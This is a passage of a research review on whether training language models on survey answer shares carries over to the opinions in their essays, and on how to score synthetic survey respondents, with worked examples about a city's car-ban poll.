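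Linked answers are useful even without a language model. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, scored 37 language models on how well they reproduced the structure of Lithuanian employees' answers to 68 questions. The best model scored 0.81. A Gaussian copula, a statistical method that generates answers from each question's distribution and the correlations between questions, scored 0.82 after the researchers fitted it to other employees' answers. The real answers of the employees the models were imitating scored 0.89.

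A developer who has only the totals for each question can make assumptions about how opinions combine. Bang and colleagues, for example, gave each simulated person a level of interest in politics, a set of values and some issues on which to depart from the party line. With the Qwen model, this lowered the correlations between unrelated issues to 1.10 times the human level on one survey. The full pattern of correlations still differed from the human one by more than sampling error would explain.

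Even whole questionnaires can't cover every position an essay takes. Huang and colleagues tested only multiple-choice answers. A resident who ticked three boxes hasn't said whether the tram should run at night or whether delivery vans should count as cars. On such points, the model has to rely on what it learned elsewhere about which opinions go together.

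## What models write after survey training and after assistant training

To test whether survey training changes a model's essays, a researcher could teach the model the share of a group that chose each answer, and count how many of its essays defend each opinion before and after. Jo ran part of this test. Other experiments have measured free text after training on longer answers, or on answers that always favour one side.

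### Training on answer letters

Jo trained a one-billion-parameter Llama assistant on 70% of the OpinionQA questions, which brought its answers to new questions closer to people's. Jo then gave the trained and original versions eight prompts without answer options and collected 100 responses to each. Two prompts asked for the model's thoughts on the death penalty and on universal healthcare. The others included a greeting and requests for the capital of France, a short story and a joke. Jo saw no discernible difference between the two versions and argues that this makes sense because the training only changed the model's choice between answer letters.

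The test is too weak to establish that a model could learn the city's 60/30/10 split and go on writing about cars exactly as before. Jo read the responses for general trends and didn't count how many supported or opposed the death penalty. Even a count could have missed a moderate change. With 100 responses from each version, the difference between two shares near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so a fall from 60% to 50% in the share taking one side could easily be chance. The model is also tiny by current standards, and a larger one might connect the letters more firmly with what they stand for.

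The result also doesn't favour any of the three kinds of essay. The prompts asked for thoughts rather than an essay defending one opinion, and Jo doesn't report which stances the responses took. Two versions would look alike if both gave arguments for and against the death penalty, or if both opposed it every time.

Jo could see side effects of the training only in other multiple-choice questions, where the model had to pick a letter. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge in which each question has one correct answer, the trained model was less certain and less accurate in almost all of the 15 subjects shown. Training on one survey topic also brought the model's answers closer to people's on nearly every other topic. For example, training on questions about politics improved the match on questions about trust in institutions.

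*From Surveys to Narratives* (2025) reports a similar drawback. It found that training on the World Values Survey alone was an ineffective way to make models adopt a culture's values. The models also did worse on other tasks and retained less factual knowledge.

### Training on words and sentences

Jo repeated the experiment with *Family Feud*, a game show in which contestants guess how 100 people answered a question. Asked to name something people read besides books, 49 people said magazines, 43 newspapers, 4 road signs and 2 billboards. Some answers take several tokens, so Jo arranged the answers in a tree. At each branch, the loss pushes the model's probability for each next token towards the share of people whose answers continue with that token. The first token gets extra weight because it determines which answers are still possible.

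The shares improved only modestly. On new questions, the average total variation distance fell by about 0.07, to 0.67. Free text changed much more obviously. Responses became shorter, about one story in three broke off early, and more stories were about a girl in a village. Jokes stopped after the set-up, as in "Why did the scarecrow win an award?", although the set-ups were more varied than the original model's jokes. Jo thinks the responses are shorter because the model had learned to produce the end-of-response marker after a word or two. These changes of form show that training on answer shares can affect prose, but they don't show that it makes the prose reflect popular opinion.

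Training a model on text that argues for a position on one subject can shift its opinions on others. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, trained separate versions of GPT-4.1 on right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced answers to 200 economics questions. All the answers were in dry academic prose that mentioned no parties or politicians. Another model then scored the trained models' responses on other subjects for political leaning. Training on the right-leaning answers moved responses to the right on topics such as criminal justice and the environment, and training on the left-leaning answers moved them to the left. Putting five of the training examples in the prompt had a similar but weaker effect. On 85 prompts designed to draw out hard-right views, the average extremity score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.09 for the original model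 to 0.28 for the one trained on right-leaning answers.

A poll is very different from 200 essays by one school of economists. The closest link between the two is an experiment in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026). The researchers trained models on multiple-choice questions and then tested them on free text. Each question described an everyday decision with two possible actions that reflected opposite values, such as planning a trip in detail or leaving the itinerary open. For each of six pairs of values, they trained a separate model towards each side, so that it always chose, say, the individual's wishes over the group's.

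The researchers then removed the options and asked the model to answer in its own words. Another model rated how strongly each answer supported the trained value, from 1 to 7, with 4 as the midpoint. For a Llama model, the average rating necessarily started at 4.00 because the researchers trained in both directions and averaged the results. It rose to 5.54 after only 48 training steps and 6.09 by the end, even though none of the training answers were free text.

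| What the model trained on | What the training favoured | Effect on free text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A letter for each survey question | Each question's own answer shares | No difference that a reader noticed |
| A word or two for each game-show question | Each question's own answer shares | Shorter responses, unfinished stories and jokes |
| A sentence describing one of two actions | The same value every time | Strong shift towards that value |
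| A written answer on economics | The same political leaning every time | Shift in leaning on unrelated topics |

The studies in the last two rows used longer training text than Jo's survey experiment, and their text always leaned in one direction. In Dierking and colleagues' Llama runs, the loss applied to the whole sentence describing an action, so training changed the probabilities of words that a model would also use in an essay. Answer letters have no such link with prose, but hundreds of poll questions, each with its own split, also give a model no single value to learn. To separate these two explanations, one could train one model on 60/30/10 splits of letters and another on the same splits of full sentences, then count the stances of their essays.

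Dierking and colleagues also trained models on Pew survey questions. They chose questions on which two groups, such as very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans, had opposite majorities, and trained each model on one group's majority answers. The models then gave their group's majority answer to 93% of new political questions on average. This doesn't fill the gap, because the training didn't use the share of each group that chose each answer, and the test used only multiple-choice questions.

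### Explanations that don't match the answer

A developer who wants a sampled essay can have the model answer the survey question first and then write in defence of that answer. This works only if the essay supports the answer, which it often didn't in Terry (2026), *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*.

Terry trained two copies of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen assistant on about a hundred examples each, all of which asked for the model's favourite sports team and gave an answer. One copy learned to name teams from the American South, and the other learned to name teams from coastal states. Terry expected the Southern copy to become more conservative and the coastal one more liberal, and asked both to rate nine political items from 0 to 9. But the two copies gave similar ratings, with no clear lean either way. Their ratings also varied much more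 than the original model's, even though the training data contained no political ratings. The original rated its support for gay marriage at 9 almost every time, while the trained copies occasionally answered 1.

Terry then inserted some of the unusual ratings into the conversation as the model's own answer and asked 50 times for an explanation of each. For its rating of 1 for gay marriage, the Southern copy sometimes wrote a defense ("The choice of 1 was to show that I do not support gay marriage"), sometimes a retraction ("My response should have been a 9"), and sometimes a statement that contradicted the rating ("Marriage equality is a basic human right"). Some explanations were gibberish, especially those from the coastal copy. The trained copies were about as erratic when explaining ratings that the original model would also have given. The original model nearly always justified its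 ratings, typically after a disclaimer that it had no personal opinions.

These results are poor evidence that the training gave the models political opinions. Terry suggests that the wider spread of ratings may be largely incoherence, and four passes over a hundred nearly identical examples could well damage a model. The results are better evidence that a model's probability of giving an answer is separate from its ability to argue for it. Yao and colleagues had the same problem with a small model. Only 58% of its replies contained the opinion it had just drawn. At that rate, a model that drew "never" for 10% of its essays on the car question would defend open roads in only about 6% of them, unless some of the essays meant to support closure defended open roads instead.

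Models can also be more flexible in free text than in multiple-choice answers. Dierking and colleagues instructed their models to follow first one value and then its opposite. Before training, the Llama model obeyed both instructions on 88% of the multiple-choice questions. After training towards one value, it did so on only 0.9%, because it chose the trained option whatever the instruction. But when it was told to follow the opposite value in free text, its answers still scored 5.12 out of 7 for that value, down from 6.28. So a model that almost never picks the option for open roads, even when told to, may still be able to write a decent essay in favour of them when asked.

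The trained models also recovered much of the lost ability after a second round of training, in which they only had to identify which of two answers fitted a stated value. They then obeyed both instructions on 95% of the questions, and without instructions they still chose the originally trained value 90% of the time. A model can therefore keep a fixed default and still write for the other side on request.

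### Writing as a member of the group and reporting its shares

Whether a model has been post-trained also matters, even without survey training. Grief-Albert and colleagues compared base models with their post-trained versions at emulation, which a sampled essay requires, and at estimation, which a weighted survey of positions requires. The questions came from a 2019 Pew survey, and the models answered for Americans in general and for six groups: Democrats, Republicans, the very liberal, the very conservative, Protestants and people with high incomes.

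For emulation, a base model continued an interview transcript. In the transcript, the interviewer asked how the participant would describe themselves politically, the participant answered "I am a Democrat", and the interviewer asked the survey question. The model then wrote the participant's reply. A post-trained model instead received an instruction to answer as a person with that attribute. Neither model saw the answer options, and each gave 100 answers per question. A model then sorted the answers into the survey's options or marked them as unusable. It agreed with a member of the research team on 74% of a sample of 200 answers.

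The table gives the average total variation distance from the human answers over the seven populations.

| Model | Emulation: base | Emulation: post-trained | Estimation: base | Estimation: post-trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3, 14 billion parameters | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

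The base model was better at emulation in all three pairs and for every population. The post-trained model was better at estimation in two pairs, with almost no difference in the 7-billion-parameter pair. Claude Opus 4.6, a frontier assistant with no public base version, had the lowest estimation error, at 0.142.

The post-trained models did badly at emulation because they kept repeating themselves. Their answers to a question were 8 to 14 times as similar to one another as the base models' answers were, measured by shared pairs of neighbouring words, even though the researchers had raised the post-trained models' temperature to 1.5. The prompt for Americans in general may have contributed, because it confusingly asked both for responses reflecting "the full range of American opinion" and for a single participant's answer. But the gap was just as clear with the prompts for specific groups,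 which had no such wording.

The base models shrank the distances between groups to about 70% of their real size, while the post-trained models roughly doubled them. Suppose people in the city centre split 80/15/5 on the car question and people further out split 40/45/15, a distance of 0.40. The two districts would then be about 0.28 apart in a base model's answers and 0.80 apart in a post-trained model's. At 0.80, the districts' opinions would overlap so little that a sampled essay "by a resident of the centre" would usually be a caricature. The base models also better reproduced which groups were close together and which were far apart.

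Drawing on work on assistant personas, Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that a post-trained model is an assistant character playing a Democrat, so the same character shapes every group's answers. A simpler explanation is that post-training makes all output less varied. The study can't distinguish between the two explanations.

Base models have practical drawbacks for writing essays. Between 13% and 21% of their answers were unusable, depending on the model, even though the answers were only short interview replies. To get an essay, a user would have to give the model the start of a document that the essay could plausibly continue, such as the letters page of a local newspaper, and discard the failures.

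Earlier work by Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, found that models can describe how a group's opinions are distributed more accurately than they can reproduce that distribution by sampling. Grief-Albert and colleagues cite this work and also compare base models with post-trained ones. Their comparison suggests that post-training widens the gap between description and sampling.

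### How assistant training changes the stance

In 2024, *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* examined how assistant training had changed Llama 2, an older family of models. The researchers collected five responses to each of 434 controversial yes-or-no questions from both the 7-billion-parameter base model and its chat version, then had GPT-4 sort them into "yes", "no", "both" and "other". The base model mostly took a side. The chat version gave "both" responses much more often, and its five responses to a question agreed with one another more often.

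Part of the reason is length. The chat version's responses to these questions averaged 412 words, compared with 37 for the base model's, which leaves room for a second side. On a related set of open questions, the researchers found that what the chat version left out was mostly unhelpful. They concluded that the variety had moved from differences between responses to differences within each response. In terms of the car question, the model went from something like sampled views to something like a survey of positions. The likeness to sampling is loose, though, because nobody compared the base model's split between "yes" and "no" with any population's.

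Even if assistant training makes a model answer "both" more often, the positions it does take are likely to be ideologically consistent. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of several models on 46 policy questions from a large American election survey. The base models' most frequent answers were split almost evenly between conservative and liberal positions, and were about as inconsistent as the median voter's or more so. Every instruction-tuned version answered as consistently as a strong partisan. The base models' inconsistency isn't necessarily like a real voter's, since tossing a coin for each answer would also produce it.

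Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, tried to find out which stage of post-training narrows the answers. The study used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model whose developers had released a version from each stage. Each version answered World Values Survey questions as people from 12 countries, using short descriptions of their age, religion and outlook. Ziaei then divided the standard deviation of the model's answers by that of the real ones, so a score of 1 means the two were equally spread out. The base model scored 1.22, meaning its answers varied more than the real ones. After the first stage, training on example responses to instructions, the score was 0.59. Preference training brought it to 0.64, and a final stage of reinforcement learning to 0.60. The model's accuracy at predicting individuals barely changed. The answers were single numbers, and the base model needed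 a different style of prompt, which may account for some of the drop.

Further training on survey answers made the narrowing worse. Ziaei's most accurate model, trained on individual respondents' answers, kept half of the human spread overall and 11% for Nigeria. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 changed fewer than 4% of its answers. Survey training in SubPOP brought the shares closer to people's, but it used a loss that has its minimum at the group's shares. Ziaei's most accurate model used direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of one answer relative to another and has no such minimum. Aiming for accuracy also narrows the spread, for the same reason that the modal essay is the best single guess. Always predicting the most common answer in each country would have been right 63.2% of the time, compared with 57.9% for the trained model, and would have left no spread.

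Training on human preferences can push even harder towards one opinion. Dierking and colleagues start from the standard formula for the model that such training aims at:

P(response after training) ∝ P(response before training) × e^(β × reward)

The reward is a score learned from raters' choices, and β is larger when training lets the model move further from where it began. Suppose a model's essays on cars split 60/30/10, with the 30% favoring weekend closure, and raters slightly prefer those essays, by 0.1 points of reward. With β at 5, the split becomes 50/41/8. With β at 50, it becomes 1/98/0. Survey training stops changing the shares once they match the survey answers, but in assistant training the effect of a small difference in reward keeps growing as β increases.

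The researchers also trained reward models on preferences from raters who disagreed. When 25% of the preferences favoured the opposite value, the models trained at the highest β chose the majority's value on 93% of the multiple-choice questions, almost the same as the 92% with unanimous raters. With a 55/45 split, they chose it on 70%. In free text, average support for the trained value also rose with unanimous raters, from 4.42 at the lowest β to 6.16 at the highest.

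So an assistant that takes one side by default may well be stating the most common view among its raters rather than among the residents. If most raters live in other cities and like pedestrian zones, the model's essays will be weak evidence of what these residents want.

Even when an assistant varies its stance, its essays may use the most typical material. Yang and colleagues ranked human texts from the most typical to the most unusual, and found that assistants fell furthest short of human variety among the unusual ones. In Harry Potter fan fiction, the passages that a model came close to matching tended to feature the books' own characters and settings, while those it missed more often had characters from other fictional worlds or fragmentary prose. The gap remained when they pooled the output of several models. If the same is true of opinion essays, a sampled essay for open roads would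 make the standard points about trade and deliveries and leave out the unusual personal reason a real resident might give. The study didn't include base models, so it doesn't show whether assistant training causes the gap.

These findings don't show what an assistant *should* write. Llama 2 may answer "both" because its raters liked such replies, but raters can like a habit that serves a particular user badly. Assistants' poor emulation gives a developer a reason to use another method for sampled essays, but no reason to think sampled essays are wrong. Dierking and colleagues treat the choice of values as a normative problem and the ability to follow them as a technical one. They accept that a narrow default can be useful when nothing is known about the user, as long as the user can override it.

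### Knowledge that the output doesn't show

A model may contain better information about a group's opinions than it uses when it answers. In *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?*, Jahanparast, Hong and Chang looked for this information in the numbers a model computes before its output. They used these numbers to estimate the share of people in each of 22 demographic groups who would choose each answer. These estimates were 52 to 66% better aligned with people's answers than the shares in the models' output. This method was competitive with fine-tuning and took nearly 300 times less computation.

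Information about the groups' opinions appeared quickly in the middle layers, about halfway through the model's calculation. The researchers traced the discrepancy to the final step, which turns the model's internal numbers into a score for every token. They also found internal features that respond to particular groups. Changing these features moved the model's answers closer to a group's answers or further from them, which is evidence that the model uses the information it contains.

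This may explain Jo's result. If a model already contains fairly accurate information about the shares, survey training may mostly correct how it uses that information to choose a letter, which need not affect an essay. Nobody has tested this explanation in Jo's model, and it doesn't fit the finding that the training also made MMLU answers worse. Methods that recover information from inside a model are also usually trained on examples of the right answers, so some of the improvement may come from the method itself.

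Among essay types, the finding is most encouraging for the weighted survey of positions. It suggests that models give poor answer shares less because of missing knowledge than because of how they produce an answer, so better ways of eliciting the figures could help. It helps less with a sampled essay, which needs the right stance to come up at the right rate, or with the reasons behind each stance, which answer shares don't contain.

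### Training essays towards chosen shares

A developer can directly train a model to express opinions in chosen proportions in its prose. Dierking and colleagues propose a method called stance-distribution matching. The model writes several free-text answers to each question, and a judge model places each answer on a seven-point scale between two opposing values. The training then rewards stances that appear less often than the developer wants. An ordinary reward can improve other aspects of the answers at the same time.

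In theory, the method changes only how often each stance appears. For a given stance, the model's choice among possible answers stays as the ordinary reward would have it. How far the shares move depends on a weight *a* between 0 and 1. Each stance's share is proportional to

(share without the correction)^(1 − *a*) × (target share)^*a*

Suppose preference training alone would produce essays on cars at 98/1/1, and the target is 60/30/10. With *a* at 0.5, the result is 90/6/4, still close to 98/1/1. With *a* at 0.9, it is 68/23/9. A weak correction therefore changes little when nearly all the model's essays start on one side.

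The researchers tried the method twice on a Llama model, each time rewarding one value while setting target shares for another. The KL divergence between the model's stances and the target fell from 0.58 to 0.24 in one run and from 1.12 to 0.67 in the other. The rewarded value became dominant in both, as intended. The results are preliminary, and the same judge that guided the training also measured its success.

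Their version of the method matches the shares over all questions about a value taken together, not for each question separately. The researchers consider this arguably the more natural target, because users need to see the different perspectives across their requests, and a model needn't give a different opinion each time someone repeats a request. But a model could then defend permanent closure in every essay about cars, as long as it leans the other way often enough on parking and bus lanes. Someone who wants sampled essays on the car question itself would have to match the shares for that question, which takes many more essays per question to estimate.

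In choosing the targets, the researchers also decided what a good answer looks like. In both runs, they gave no weight to the neutral score in the middle of the scale, so the training discouraged answers that took neither side. In one run, the share of neutral answers fell from 24% to 14%. An essay setting out the residents' views evenly would probably get the neutral score, so training on these targets would discourage it. Researchers could use the same method with a target that puts most of the weight on the middle, or all of it on permanent closure.

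## What counts as success for synthetic respondents

Researchers have to define a good set of essays before they can say whether survey training improved a model's essays, because the same hundred essays can get a perfect score on one measure and the worst possible score on another. The definition matters most for synthetic respondents, where a model's output replaces a person's answer in a survey or interview.

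### Scoring three models

Suppose three models have learned to match the residents' 60/30/10 split when they answer the car question with a letter. When a user asks for an essay, the first model always argues for permanent closure. The second picks a view at random, with the same 60/30/10 probabilities. The third always sets out all three views and takes no side. A researcher collects 100 essays from each model and sorts them by stance, with an extra category for essays that don't take one.

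| Model's essays | Essays with the modal stance | Total variation distance from the residents | Views in each essay | Views in all 100 essays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always the modal view | 100% | 0.40 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| A sampled view | About 60% | Near 0 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Always a survey of positions | 0% | 1 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The first model's distance is 0.40 because its essays leave out the 40% of residents who want something other than permanent closure. The sampling model's shares match the residents' apart from chance variation. Each of its essays contains one view, but together they almost certainly contain all three, since 100 draws would miss a view with 10% support only about once in 38,000 tries. The third model's essays all fall in the extra category, which the poll didn't offer. That category contains no residents, so the distance is 1.

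That last figure depends heavily on the sorting rule. If the researcher files each essay under the view it presents first, and the model always starts with permanent closure, the third model gets 100% and 0.40, like the first. If the researcher splits each essay equally among the three views, the distance is 0.27. If the researcher splits each essay according to the percentages it reports, and those are correct, the distance is 0.

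People could agree on every number in the table and still disagree about whether the training transferred to the essays, because they want different things from an essay. Someone who thinks the essay should state the modal view would say that the training transferred perfectly in the first model and not at all in the third. Someone who wants sampled views would choose the second model and consider the first a failure, even though its letters were perfect. Someone who wants the range of opinions would say that only the third model had learned to write the right essay.

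None of the scores shows that the survey training *caused* the essays, either. The first model may have argued for permanent closure before it was trained on the poll. Scoring essays written before and after training would help, and so would training a second copy of each model on the reversed split, 10/30/60. If the training determines what the models write, the first model's copy should always argue for open roads, and the sampling model's copy should do so six times in ten. The third model's copy would still take no side, so the researcher would have to check whether the percentages in its essays had changed.

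### Noise and coding errors

Even a perfect sampler won't score exactly 0. In a batch of 100 essays, the number for permanent closure typically misses 60 by about four, and the other two counts miss by smaller amounts. With *n* essays, the average distance is approximately

0.4 × [√(0.6 × 0.4/*n*) + √(0.3 × 0.7/*n*) + √(0.1 × 0.9/*n*)] ≈ 0.5/√*n*

That gives 0.05 for 100 essays and 0.01 for about 2,500. With 100 essays, about one perfect sampler in 25 would score above 0.10, so a researcher can't reliably tell a perfect sampler from a model whose true split is 65/25/10. The poll also adds noise, about 0.016 if it reached 1,000 residents.

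The right standard for a model is therefore the distance between a sample of real people's answers and those of their whole group. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, estimated the best achievable score for each group by repeatedly taking a third of the human respondents and scoring their answers as if a model had given them. For the essays, a short program could draw 100 stances according to the residents' shares, repeat this thousands of times, and record how far each draw falls from those shares.

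Coding errors are a different problem, because collecting more essays doesn't remove them. They can also make a perfect sampler look worse and a one-sided model look better. Suppose the person or model sorting the essays misclassifies 10% of the essays in each category, dividing them evenly between the other two. A perfect sampler's essays would then appear to split 56/30.5/13.5, a distance of 0.04. The first model's essays, which all argue for permanent closure, would appear to split 90/5/5, and its distance would fall from 0.40 to 0.30.

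Errors of this kind can be large. When Grief-Albert and colleagues had a model sort free-text answers into survey options, it disagreed with a member of the team on 26% of a sample. If a quarter of the car essays were sorted wrongly, the perfect sampler would score about 0.10 and the one-sided model about 0.17, which would remove most of the difference between them.

### Different uses need different scores

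D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026), in *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*, argue that researchers should choose the measure according to what they want the synthetic answers for. They distinguish three kinds of validity. Predictive validity is how closely the model's answers match those of the individuals it simulates, which matters for filling in a missing answer. Distributional validity is how closely the distribution of the model's answers matches that of people's answers in average, spread and shape. Substantive validity is whether the answers preserve the relationships a researcher wants to study, such as differences between age groups or countries. They refuse to combine the three into one score, because the weights would be arbitrary and the score could hide a failure that matters.

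Their test shows why. They gave four models the profiles of real respondents to a 2024 survey across the European Union and asked for each person's answers about AI. They also trained a random forest, a conventional statistical method, on other respondents' answers. The table gives the results for general attitudes to AI, measured by averaging the answers to five questions on a scale from 1 to 4.

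| Source of the answers | Average squared error for individuals | Spread, relative to people's | Wasserstein distance | Correlation with real country averages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random forest | 0.246 | 0.48 | 0.229 | Not compared |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.292 | 0.54 | 0.221 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.335 | 0.78 | 0.171 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.364 | 0.85 | 0.119 | 0.48 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.627 | 1.33 | 0.250 | 0.58 |

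Of the four language models, Claude came closest to individuals' answers, GPT came closest to the overall distribution, and Gemini best reproduced the differences between countries. GPT reproduced those differences worst, so a researcher who chose the model closest to the overall distribution would have chosen the wrong one for comparing countries such as Poland and Portugal.

The random forest predicted individuals best, but its predictions had less than half the spread of real answers. Good predictions normally vary less than the answers they predict. The total variation in people's answers is the variation between profiles plus the variation among people who share a profile. A predictor that gives its best guess for each profile leaves out the second part, just as a modal essay leaves out the 40% of residents who disagree with it. More spread is not always better, though. Grok's answers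 varied more than people's did, yet they were further from the real distribution than any other model's.

Synthetic answers with too little spread can lead researchers to plan experiments that are too small. The number of people an experiment needs grows with the square of the spread in their answers. Claude's answers had 0.54 of the real spread, so a researcher who used them to plan an experiment on these attitudes would recruit about 29% of the people required.

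A good result on one topic is also weak evidence of a good result on another. On questions about specific uses of AI at work, such as monitoring staff or dismissing them automatically, all four models' answers were too negative by 0.26 to 0.69 points on the four-point scale.

The framework fits modal and sampled essays well. The best guess for each resident does better on predictive validity, and sampling does better on distributional validity. The framework doesn't account for essays that survey several positions, because it allows each respondent only one answer per question. That is reasonable for a questionnaire, but a low score under this framework is not evidence that an essay setting out three views is bad.

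### Standing in for one interviewee

Someone who wants to rehearse an interview about cars needs one person's view, so the third model is no use. "One person" could mean a particular resident, such as the nurse who lives by the station, or any believable resident with a nurse's circumstances.

*Answering the persona, not the person* describes 14,000 synthetic respondents, each based on one real participant in the European Social Survey. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini received 31 facts about each participant, including country, age, health and 21 personal values, and answered 15 attitude questions as that person. The researchers also used the human data to estimate the answer to expect from someone with each profile.

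The synthetic answers correlated more strongly with these expected answers than real people's answers did, averaging 0.59 for Gemini and 0.55 for GPT-5-mini, compared with 0.44 for the real people. But their correlation with the answers of the person behind each profile was only 0.28 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini. The researchers call this over-determination, because the profile determines the model's answer much more strongly than a person's.

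The low correlation with the particular person is less serious than it looks, because the 31 facts explained about 19% of the variation in people's answers. Two real people with the same profile would therefore correlate at only about 0.19. A stranger with the nurse's profile would be a realistic interviewee, but would match the nurse's answers less well than either model does. A test against particular individuals therefore penalises the variety that a realistic set of interviewees should have.

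The better evidence of a problem is how little the models' answers vary once the profile is fixed. The variation explained by the profile, divided by the total variation in people's answers, was 0.62 for Gemini, 0.47 for GPT-5-mini and 0.19 for people. On average, the most popular option received about 46% of the models' answers and 30% of people's. In the most extreme case, a question about interest in politics, 80% of Gemini's answers and 89% of GPT-5-mini's were "quite interested", compared with 33% of people's.

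Asking the model again doesn't fix this. In the study, GPT-5-mini answered the same questions three times for each of 1,000 profiles. The variation between runs was only 12% of the variation among real people that the profiles don't explain. If essays follow the same pattern, ten essays by "a shopkeeper in the centre" would all be versions of the essay one expects from a shopkeeper, though a few of ten real shopkeepers would probably want the cars gone.

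Leaving out part of the profile doesn't help much either. When the researchers withheld the three facts that had most influenced GPT-5-mini's answers to each question, the answers became less varied, and the share of the most popular option rose from 45% to 55%. Adding facts seems equally unpromising. The paper cites a study by Peng and colleagues in which "digital twins", models built to imitate particular people, had an accuracy of 0.748 when given each person's answers to more than 500 questions and 0.746 when given only demographic facts.

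The claim that synthetic answers are more typical applies only to how answers differ between profiles. Their overall level was often wrong. Both models overstated people's interest in politics and their readiness to take personal responsibility for the climate. Before the researchers corrected for such shifts, Gemini's answers were on average slightly further from the expected ones than real people's were. The prompt may also have exaggerated how typical the synthetic answers were, because it always listed the personal values immediately before the question.

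In *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, Smith (2026) reports for the Pew Research Center that synthetic respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some answers look nearly universal. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compared four models with two large surveys and found that the models greatly overstated how well identity predicts attitudes, and that using a larger model didn't solve the problem.

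### The form of an open answer

A synthetic respondent's answer also has to sound like one a person would give in an interview. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, a study of crowd workers who let AI fill in their surveys, Xu and Malkin (2026) asked 250 people about drones and privacy and flagged those who admitted using AI or repeatedly pasted in text from outside. The main analysis included 199 participants, 46 of whom were suspected AI users. On a question about how drone operators should handle people's data, suspected AI answers raised a median of four themes and ran to 31 words, compared with one theme and 12 words for the others.

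The AI answers were also more alike than people's answers. Each one included more themes than a person's answer, but they tended to include the same themes in similar language. A researcher who counted only the themes in each answer would wrongly think the AI respondents were more diverse than people.

This is indirect evidence about synthetic respondents. Nobody knows what the workers typed into their chatbots, and probably few asked for an answer in the voice of a particular person. In the study, 41 of the 46 suspected users came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, where data quality was poor in other ways, while most of the others came from a different platform. The themes were also safeguards, such as deleting the data, so one person could want all four in an answer about drones, unlike four opposing views in an essay about cars.

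Results from simulated respondents are mixed. In *What Would GPT Click* (2026), which tested how people use websites, synthetic answers to open questions were shorter than human ones (9 words against 13) and less varied in meaning. *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) found that, with suitable prompts and temperature settings, models could match people's diversity and range of topics when describing places. The remaining differences were mostly in style, including the models' heavier use of elaborate compound adjectives.

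Training a model to be less wordy, at least, seems easy. In *LLMs Don't Respond Like Humans*, Huang, Sepulvado and Lerner (2025) compared about 1,000 Americans' answers to "what does AI mean to you?" with those of several models. The unmodified models' answers differed clearly from people's in length and variety of vocabulary. After training on just 100 human answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo came much closer on both. Its answers included "hype", "AI is the future!" and "Soulless software created by the devil himself". These show a range of attitudes, but the researchers measured length, readability and vocabulary, not how often each attitude appeared. A model could therefore match people on all three measures and still give enthusiastic answers far too often.

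### Training for shares or for individuals

Developers who know which kind of success they need can choose the training to match. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared training methods on 2.9 million answers from about 400,000 participants in 210 American experiments. They trained the models on 170 of the experiments and had them predict answers in the other 40.

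Supervised training applies cross-entropy to the answer each participant gave, so its loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the share of participants who gave each answer. Matching those shares does not minimise the loss in contrastive preference training, which uses direct preference optimisation. The model is given two answers to the same question, one from a particular participant and one from someone who answered differently, and learns what distinguishes people by being trained to prefer that participant's answer.

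The table shows results for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Accuracy is 100 minus the average error, with error measured as a percentage of the answer scale's length.

| Version | Accuracy for individuals | Wasserstein distance from people's answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 72.9 | 0.205 |
| Supervised training | 69.5 | 0.151 |
| Contrastive preference training | 74.0 | 0.181 |
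| Uniform guess | 61.2 | 0.203 |
| Resampled human answers | Not applicable | 0.125 |

Before any training, the model's distribution of answers was no better than a uniform guess. Supervised training brought it much closer to people's but made individual predictions slightly worse. Preference training improved the distribution less but gave the best individual predictions.

The drop in accuracy after supervised training isn't necessarily a fault. If the same scoring applied to the car question, a model that answered "always" every time would score 75 and a perfect sampler would score 67. Kolluri and colleagues found in their own data that always guessing the middle of the scale, which ignores the question, was more accurate in 30% of cases than sampling from the true distribution of human answers. They therefore consider matching the distribution more important than accuracy for simulated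 experiments, whose results usually depend on group averages and spreads.

The contrast between the two methods doesn't always hold. The researchers also trained a smaller Llama model on some versions of an experiment and tested it on others, for example with a different news story before the same question. Supervised training did better on both measures, with an accuracy of 74.2% against 71.2% and a distance of 0.077 against 0.208. But when the experiments were familiar and only the participants were new, preference training again predicted individuals better, raising accuracy from 71% to 75% with a tenth of the participants' data.

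How a researcher asks for the answer can matter as much as the training. Ahnert and colleagues compared eight ways of getting survey answers from a model, using ten models and 32 million simulated responses. On three of their four surveys, making the model pick one of the listed options matched individuals' answers best. Asking it to state a probability for every option, then averaging these over the people in a group, matched groups best. Letting it write freely and sorting the text afterwards was best at neither, although it predicted individuals better than the common method of reading the first token's probabilities.

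Kolluri and colleagues tested only questions with fixed answers. Their results are a good reason to use supervised training if the model has to answer the city's poll in the right proportions, but they don't show that the opinions in its essays will follow those proportions.

### Forecasting a poll

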